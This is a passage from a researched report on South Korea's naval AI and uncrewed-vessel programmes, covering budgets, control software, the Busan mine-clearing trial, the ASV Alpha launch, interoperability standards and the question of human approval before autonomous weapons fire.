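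The project is still at an early stage. In October 2025 the navy proposed converting the light carrier requirement into one for the new ship. A year later the Joint Chiefs of Staff were still reviewing the change, and the navy wanted a decision before the end of 2026. The Defense Post reports that HD Hyundai Heavy Industries will research the ship's concept and design, but the navy has no contract to build it. In July 2025 the navy was aiming to have the ship in service in the late 2030s, but in October 2026 it told the Assembly that the ship would enter service by the early 2040s, as Oh (2026) reported in *해군 "3만t급 유·무인전력모함 2040년대 초 전력화…핵잠 운용 준비 본격화*.

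### The ministry's AI and drone plans

The MND was working on more immediate uses of AI. On 29 August 2025 Vice Minister Lee Doo-hee chaired a conference on defence AI, which Asia Economy covered in *"AI Policy and Battle Assistants" to Be Introduced*. Officials heard reports on AI projects for 2026, on giving companies access to military data, and on a plan to test AI-based manned-unmanned teaming. The ministry had put its AI work under a single office and was about to open the director's post to private-sector candidates.

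Ahn chaired a review meeting in November with the services' vice chiefs of staff. The Ministry of National Defense's *Preparing for the future battlefield through innovation and cooperation* (2025) describes two kinds of software assistant, one that would advise the minister on policy and another that would help commanders in battle. The ministry also listed the trial plan among the subjects it had been discussing. Neither its statement nor Asia Economy's article gives a date or identifies the units or vehicles taking part, so the plan can't be tied to any naval vessel.

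The ministry's drone policy of 26 June 2026 was more specific. Ahn first announced 110,000 drones by 2029, but the ministry later corrected the total to about 60,000, with around 11,000 due in 2026 (*SKorea Says to Train 500,000 'Drone Warriors' to Counter NKorea*, Reuters via Asharq Al-Awsat). *S. Korea to field 20,000 drones, train 500,000 'drone warriors'* (Jeon, 2026) describes the 60,000 as training drones, which would help teach 500,000 service members to use a drone as a kind of second personal weapon. Separately, the ministry wanted more than 20,000 cheap, expendable drones for reconnaissance and attack, and a long-range loitering munition called K-LUCAS.

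These numbers mostly cover small aircraft for soldiers, and neither report gives the navy's share. The reorganisation that came with them may matter more to the navy. The ministry was breaking up its central Drone Operations Command, which had become notorious for its flights into North Korea under President Yoon. Its units would pass to the services, and the navy would be able to run its own surveillance and strike missions with drones.

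The name Navy Sea GHOST seems to have faded from official use since President Lee Jae-myung's government took office in June 2025. It does not appear in the ministry's November statement or in Jeon's account of the drone policy. Those two omissions are weak evidence, since a ministry writing about all the services might have little reason to mention a navy concept. Asia Economy's report on the carrier is stronger evidence. The ship would be the centre of the force that the concept described, yet in the explanation quoted there the navy mentions only manned-unmanned teaming and a kill web. In June 2026 the navy held a seminar on an "AI manned-unmanned" advanced navy, iNews24 reported, again without the old name in the title. Forecast International still treats the carrier as part of Navy Sea GHOST, and the carrier does continue that concept, even if officials now prefer other words.

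### The 2027 budget

In September 2026 the ministry requested 73.27 trillion won for 2027. The request included 772.7 billion won for AI and manned-unmanned systems, up 55.5% from 2026, according to MLex's *South Korean defense ministry to spend 55% more on AI, new tech* (2026). That implies a 2026 budget of about 497 billion won for these systems.

The Assembly passed a smaller budget on 2 December. The total fell by a net 621.8 billion won, mainly because a stronger won had made foreign weapons cheaper, according to The Korea Herald's *2027 defense budget to rise 7.3%, surpassing 70 tr-won mark* (2026). The AI allocation fell to 721.3 billion won, according to Lee's *내년 국방예산 72조6559억 확정* (2026).

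| | 2026 budget | 2027 request | 2027 as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All defence spending | 67.70 trillion won | 73.28 trillion won | 72.66 trillion won |
| AI and manned-unmanned systems | 496.8 billion won | 772.7 billion won | 721.3 billion won |
| Share of the total | 0.73% | 1.05% | 0.99% |

AI spending will still grow by 45.2%, compared with 7.3% for defence as a whole. But the Assembly cut the AI request by 6.7% and the total by only 0.8%. The exchange rate accounts for more than half of the gross cuts across the budget, but it is a less obvious reason to cut a programme built largely around domestic technology. The Assembly also added 15 billion won for research on drone swarms, according to Jeon (2026), *국방예산 첫 70조 돌파…전작권·자주국방 예산 32% 증액*.

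None of these accounts gives each service's share of the AI money or identifies a naval project it will fund. One new item is 28.5 billion won for trials of "physical AI" (machines that act in the physical world) in transport, guarding bases and handling dangerous materials. The ministry chose these jobs because machines could replace many people in them. Most of the work is on land. The multi-year contract for the two reconnaissance USVs equals about 5.5% of the AI allocation for 2027. Building the drone carrier would cost as much as three and a half to four years of that allocation, so the navy would have to find most of the money elsewhere in the arms budget.

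It will have strong competition there. In its September request, the ministry sought to raise spending on the KF-21, South Korea's own fighter, from 1.4 trillion to 3.3 trillion won, according to The Korea Times' *Defense ministry seeks 8.2% budget increase for 2027 amid OPCON transition* (2026). That increase was more than twice the entire AI request. The ministry also wanted to bring long-range air defence missiles and a large reconnaissance drone into service about a year early. It linked much of this spending to its plan to take back wartime command of South Korean forces from the United States.

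Financial News (2026) reported that smaller drones in the same request, intended for coastal surveillance, received 240 million won after officials had sought 43.4 billion, a cut of more than 99%. The drones had failed to meet performance requirements, so it was sensible to delay buying them.

The nuclear-powered submarine competes most directly with the carrier for funding, because both are large naval projects due at about the same time. The September request included only about 100 billion won for the submarine, but its costs will rise once construction starts. On 6 November a DAPA committee approved the basic plan. DAPA expects to sign a contract by the end of 2027, launch the first boat in the mid-2030s and deploy it after the late 2030s, according to The Korea Times' *Arms review committee approves plan for nuclear-powered submarine project* (2026). If the navy keeps to both schedules,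 it will be paying for both projects through much of the 2030s. Joon Ha Park (2026), in *South Korea's nuclear submarine push raises questions over near-term defenses*, warns that the navy is already finding it harder to maintain its existing defences while North Korea modernises its fleet.

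## Control software and sea trials, December 2025 to November 2026

By late 2025 South Korean companies had several hulls and many designs for uncrewed vessels, but much less of the software needed for them to fight beside a crewed ship. On 23 December, HJ Shipbuilding & Construction announced a state project to develop this software for Batch-II of the combat USV. HJ's consortium with LIG Nex1 and HD Hyundai Heavy Industries had become preferred bidder in August.

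HJ signed its agreement with the Korea Research Institute for Defense Technology Planning and Advancement (KRIT), according to Ocean News' *HJSC Signs Pact to Develop Integrated Control and Autonomous Technologies*. The Asia Business Daily names ADD instead, probably by mistake, since its English text is an AI translation and NextGenDefense also names KRIT. The government is contributing about 49 billion won over 60 months, to December 2030.

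LIG Nex1 is developing three connected systems. The integrated control system handles navigation and high-level command, and connects the vessel to the crewed fleet. The weapons control system operates and launches weapons, which sailors on board would normally do. The autonomous mission system plans the mission, coordinates it with other vessels and carries it out. If a crewed ship ordered the vessel to investigate a distant contact, for example, the mission system would work out how to do it, and the integrated control system would steer the vessel there. The weapons control system would operate only if the contact proved hostile.

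HD Hyundai and HJ will design and build a large USV to test this software at sea. Ocean News and The Asia Business Daily both say the vessel is meant to verify integrated control and autonomous missions. Neither mentions firing weapons from it, so the launch system may have to be tested elsewhere.

The schedule is slow compared with the government's ambitions. The timetable Park cites sets the move from semi-autonomy to autonomy for 2028, almost three years before this project ends. NextGenDefense describes the work as preparation for Batch-II's development phase, so the navy is unlikely to have a finished Batch-II vessel until well into the 2030s.

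### Hanwha's test vessel and the mine trial at Busan

Hanwha Systems, which is outside the consortium, launched a larger test vessel, a 30-tonne USV, at Busan in June 2026 and began trials between there and Jangmok Port on Geoje Island. Rahmat reports that the company will use the vessel until the end of 2027 to test autonomous navigation, mission management and automatic machinery control.

On 30 June Hanwha also opened a permanent laboratory in Pohang with the Korea Institute of Robot Convergence. The partners have worked together since 2017, when they began developing a way to guide a submersible into its dock. They later worked on submersibles that search as a swarm and on a mine-clearing system, according to Shin in *Robotics Convergence Research Institute and HANWHA SYSTEMS Open Joint Research Lab*. The new laboratory will study how uncrewed craft can plan missions and divide the tasks.

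Hanwha and the navy tested such a mission at Busan Naval Base that summer. Quwa's *South Korea Tests Manned-Unmanned Teaming (MUM-T) for Mine Warfare* (2026) dates the event to 3 August, but Majumdar's *South Korea demonstrates MUM-T tactics for mine countermeasures* (2026) gives that as the day Hanwha announced it. Hanwha called the event a demonstration, while the navy called it a combat experiment. The event took up the idea of combined mine clearance that the ministry had assigned to the 5th Flotilla in 2022.

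In the scenario, an unexplained explosion at sea revealed that enemy mines were blockading the port of Busan. The force consisted of the 730-tonne minesweeper *Ongjin*, Hanwha's Haeryeong and 30-tonne USV, an autonomous submersible and aerial reconnaissance drones. OneWeb satellites connected them, and controllers on shore could direct several uncrewed craft at once.

An operator first typed or spoke an order in ordinary language to find the mines around the site of the explosion. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, turned the order into a search plan. The model took account of the weather and currents, because a current can push a submersible off course and leave gaps in the search area. It sent the plan to *Ongjin*'s captain as a recommendation rather than directly to the vehicles.

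Haeryeong then set out with the minesweeper behind it while a drone surveyed the area from above. It released the submersible, which sent back data as it followed the planned search pattern. Hanwha's Automatic Mine Detection System classified the objects it found and determined the mines' positions. The crewed and uncrewed vessels then moved into place to dispose of the mines.

The two USVs only simulated clearing mines, according to Quwa. There were no live mines, and neither boat had minesweeping equipment, which Hanwha expects to add later. Majumdar, following Hanwha's account, writes that the boats "successfully neutralised the threat", but this refers to the simulation.

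Neither account specifies whether the navy put dummy mines on the seabed or simulated them on a computer, so it is less clear how thoroughly the exercise tested the search. An exercise with simulated mines would have tested communications and planning but provided little evidence about detection, because the submersible's sonar and the detection software would have had no real objects to find.

Hanwha and the navy do not appear to have published any measured results. Useful results would include the share of mines found, the number of false alarms and the time taken, preferably with the same figures for a crewed minehunter searching the same area. Even a high detection rate can be inadequate, because a system with an independent 95% chance of finding each mine would miss at least one in a field of 20 about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64).

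Lee Kwang-hoon, an officer in the Navy Operations Command's division for uncrewed operations, judged the concept valid enough for future use. That conclusion is reasonable with regard to how the work was divided, because the exercise showed that a crewed ship, boats, drones and a submersible could follow one plan under one commander, the central idea of Navy Sea GHOST. The exercise was weaker evidence that they could open a mined port.

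Hanwha already has a contract that could put this software on a warship. In November 2024, DAPA hired it to make the combat management system for the navy's next minehunter. Quwa reports that the system is due by 2029 and will include automated mission planning, AI mine detection, and mine disposal that combines crewed and uncrewed systems. Majumdar writes in *Hanwha Systems to build CMS for South Korean navy minesweeper* that the system's modular design will make it easier to add weapons later. But after the Busan event, Majumdar found it unclear how the navy would use the technologies shown there or whether it planned more demonstrations in 2026.

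### ASV Alpha

HD Hyundai and the American defence company Anduril launched a much larger vessel, the 600-ton ASV Alpha, at Ulsan on 12 November 2026. They built it to compete for US Navy orders. In September the US Navy had announced plans to buy 30 medium-sized uncrewed vessels, according to *HD HHI and Anduril Launch 600-Ton ASV Alpha in Ulsan* (Vavasseur, 2026).

The vessel runs two sets of software. HD Hyundai's VAone handles navigation, monitors the engines and responds to damage. The last two jobs are especially important on a ship with no crew to restart a pump or close a valve by hand. Anduril's Lattice plans the mission, coordinates tactics and operates the equipment on board.

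HD Hyundai and Anduril first tested VAone and Lattice together in October off Long Beach, California, on a converted 368-ton former US Navy vessel. Vavasseur's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Integrated VAone and Lattice USV Autonomy* (Naval News, 2026) reports that the vessel sailed in formation, changed missions on the way and handled simulated machinery failures. These are useful tests for a ship meant to stay at sea for long periods, but none involved combat.

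Alpha was launched about 12 months after the contract was announced and about seven months after construction began. According to Choi Ran (2026), in *사람 없는 600톤 군함 떴다⋯HD현대·美안두릴, 무인수상함 '알파' 진수*, HD Hyundai saved time by starting to cut steel once it had roughly settled the shape of the hull. It also bought equipment that suppliers could deliver within a year and fitted the design around it, instead of designing the ship first.

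HD Hyundai contrasts this with the roughly nine years a new warship usually takes from concept to launch. The comparison exaggerates Alpha's speed, because a navy spends part of those nine years deciding what it needs, whereas the companies decided that for themselves. Even so, a year is very fast for a 600-ton ship, and South Korea's own combat USV is less than a quarter of that size.

The companies say Alpha could do the work of a 1,000-ton corvette that has a crew of about 50, including combat against ships, aircraft and submarines. It could carry any weapon or sensor that fits in a 40-foot container. For now, they describe its missions as reconnaissance, surveillance and gathering information at sea. After trials off Ulsan, a transport ship is due to bring it to the United States on 30 January 2027. Anduril will then take ownership, and it hopes to finish testing there by mid-2027.

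HD Hyundai wants to use the results to win work on the Korean navy's combined force, and then to sell to allied countries. The software is more likely to reach the navy than the hull, which is far larger than anything in the combat USV plans. The two companies had already agreed to put Anduril's mission software on USVs that HD Hyundai was developing for the Korean market. Financial News' *HD Hyundai, Partners with Anduril.. Accelerating Entry into US-Korea Naval Market* (2025) dates that agreement to 6 August 2025. They expected to unveil a Korean prototype around 2027, according to Naval News' *HD Hyundai Expands Cooperation with Anduril*.

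HD Hyundai is building a test vessel for LIG's mission software in the state project while preparing a Korean prototype that will use Anduril's software. The two products could compete for use on the same warship.

### Getting rival vessels to work together

The navy could therefore receive vessels with at least three different sets of software.

| Software | Developer | Vessel used for testing | Timetable |
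|---|---|---|---|
| Combat USV Batch-II control and mission systems | LIG Defense and Aerospace | Large USV from HD Hyundai and HJ, not yet built | State project to December 2030 |
| Autonomous navigation and mission management | Hanwha Systems | 30-tonne USV | Trials to the end of 2027 |
| VAone and Lattice | HD Hyundai and Anduril | ASV Alpha | US trials in the first half of 2027; Korean prototype around 2027 |

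Competition may produce better software, but it makes a mixed fleet harder to run. If four types of crewed ship had to control six types of uncrewed craft, and every type used its own message format, the navy might need 24 separate interfaces (4 × 6). With a common format, each of the ten types would need only one, and a seventh type of uncrewed craft would add one more interface instead of four.

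Hanwha designed the 30-tonne vessel's software to follow the Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture (UMAA), the US Navy's standard for how the software parts of an uncrewed vessel connect. If a navigation program and a mission planner both follow the standard, engineers can replace one without rewriting the other, even when different companies made them. That would let the navy put a better mine detector on an existing boat without needing the boat's builder for every change.

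Rahmat reports that Hanwha describes UMAA as a framework that enables vessels to assess situations and carry out missions independently, which somewhat overstates its role. UMAA is a standard for connections. It can make it easier to install software that does those things, but how well a vessel does them depends on the software. To work together, two vessels that both follow UMAA also need a compatible data link and an agreed way to share orders. So far, Hanwha has only designed its software to conform to UMAA. It demonstrated Haeryeong's autonomous navigation under South Korean standards, and the software has not yet been validated against UMAA.

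Hanwha is interested in the American UMAA standard partly because it sees it as a step towards selling abroad. Hong Yun-seok, who heads Hanwha Systems' research centre, told a navy seminar on 17 June 2026 that manned-unmanned teaming would need a common architecture and that ADD was currently responsible for it in South Korea, iNews24 reported. Kim Jae-kyung, the research head at LIG Defense and Aerospace, also called for standard data and communications and an open architecture that could be expanded. The agreement between the two main rivals is encouraging, although each would presumably prefer a standard close to its own products.

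On 8 September the navy brought ADD into a wider effort to develop uncrewed maritime systems together with the Korea Research Institute of Ships and Ocean Engineering (KRISO), as Oh (2026) reported in *해군, AI 유무인 복합전투체계 '네이비 씨 고스트' 본격화… ADD·KRISO와 해양무인체계 공동개발*. Oh describes this as the start of full-scale work on Navy Sea GHOST, so the old name was evidently still in use. The partnership would be a sensible place to settle the common architecture, because ADD could set the rules before the companies deliver incompatible vessels.

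### Nine information systems

The navy needs to combine its own data as well as connect its vessels. It operates nine separate information systems, according to Telecompaper's *Naver Cloud partners South Korean Navy on AI-based maritime data analysis*. On 30 November 2026, Edaily reported that the navy's Maritime Intelligence Group, Hannam University and Naver Cloud, part of South Korea's largest internet company, had agreed to work on the problem. They plan to combine data on sea conditions, weather and the seabed with images and sound recordings. AI built on these data would support military operations and searches for missing people, according to Lee (2026), in *네이버클라우드, AI로 해군 해양 작전 지원 추진 MOU*.

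Such data could be very useful to a combined force. The plan at Busan depended on weather and currents, submersibles need maps of the seabed, and submarine hunters need to know how sound is travelling through the water that day. But the agreement is a memorandum of understanding, so the partners still have to turn it into a working system.

Naver Cloud had set out its approach to military AI at its own seminar on 18 September. It would first train a "semi-finished" model on public and unclassified military data. Its engineers would then take the model and their tools into the closed military network and finish the training with secret data, iNews24 reported. The forces would keep control of both the data and the model. Naver calls this "sovereign AI" and argues that defence cannot depend on foreign technology, which would also be an argument against using Lattice on a Korean warship.

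Naver also wants to give different drones and sensors a shared set of meanings, which goes beyond a common message format. If one boat uses "threat" for any unidentified vessel and another uses it only for a confirmed enemy, software that merges their reports will produce a misleading picture, even if it can read both.

Naver calls itself a newcomer to defence. Its executives recommended starting with logistics, education and administration, where the forces already have data and can measure results. Naval operations are a much harder test than any of these. Naver showed an AI steering a drone in a simulation and said it was also testing real aircraft, but did not say what type they were or who was running the tests.

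### How much to leave to the machine

The navy's 2022 plan ends with full autonomy. At the June seminar, the navy's chief, Admiral Kim Kyung-ryul, spoke of quickly applying AI to every kind of mission, but the research heads of the two companies that would supply much of the technology were more cautious.

Hong said that how far people trusted AI in defence would determine whether systems became fully or only partly autonomous. Kim Jae-kyung insisted that autonomous command remain centred on people, and said the military could use an AI only if it could explain why the AI had acted. Both companies stand to profit from more autonomy, which makes their caution more credible, though they also have reason to reassure the officers who buy from them.

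The Busan example suggests what an explanation might involve. A captain can check a proposed search route against a chart, the currents and the position of the explosion, and reject it if it makes no sense. Checking the mine detector is harder. A captain who sees only a list of mines has little choice but to believe it. A specialist can dispute a result if the system also shows the sonar image and the features that led to it. Even then, the crew would see only what the system had flagged and might never learn of a mine it had missed.

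The captain at Busan had to approve the plan before it was carried out, which is closer to what specialists call "in the loop" than to "operator-on-the-loop", the term Quwa uses. "On the loop" usually means that a machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The difference matters far more for weapons, because a person who must approve each shot can prevent a mistake by doing nothing, while a supervisor has to notice the mistake and intervene in time.

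The navy has said that the combat USV's software would need human approval before an attack. HD Hyundai takes a similar position on Alpha. Choi Ran reported that Kim Hyung-taek, an executive at the group's shipbuilding holding company, said it was technically possible for the vessel to attack automatically but that a person still made the final decision to fire. The limit is therefore a matter of policy, and a government could change it without new technology.

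In September 2024 South Korea also hosted the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) and endorsed its non-binding *Blueprint for Action*. Under the blueprint, people remain responsible for the effects of military AI. It also calls for appropriate human involvement, including human judgement and control over the use of force. Governments have plenty of room to decide what is "appropriate", so a rule much weaker than requiring a person to approve every shot might satisfy it.

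Swarms will make the stricter rule harder to follow. If ten attack boats approach at 40 knots from two nautical miles away, they arrive in three minutes, which gives a single operator an average of 18 seconds to judge each boat's target. The navy could assign more operators, but it expects to have fewer sailors. Approving the whole attack at once would save time, but the operator would check each target much less carefully.

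If jamming cuts a boat's link to its operators, the boat cannot receive permission to fire. It must then hold its fire, turn back or attack without new approval. The first two options are safer, but they would let North Korea stop an attack by jamming the boat. The third would remove the human check while the operators could not see what the boat was doing.
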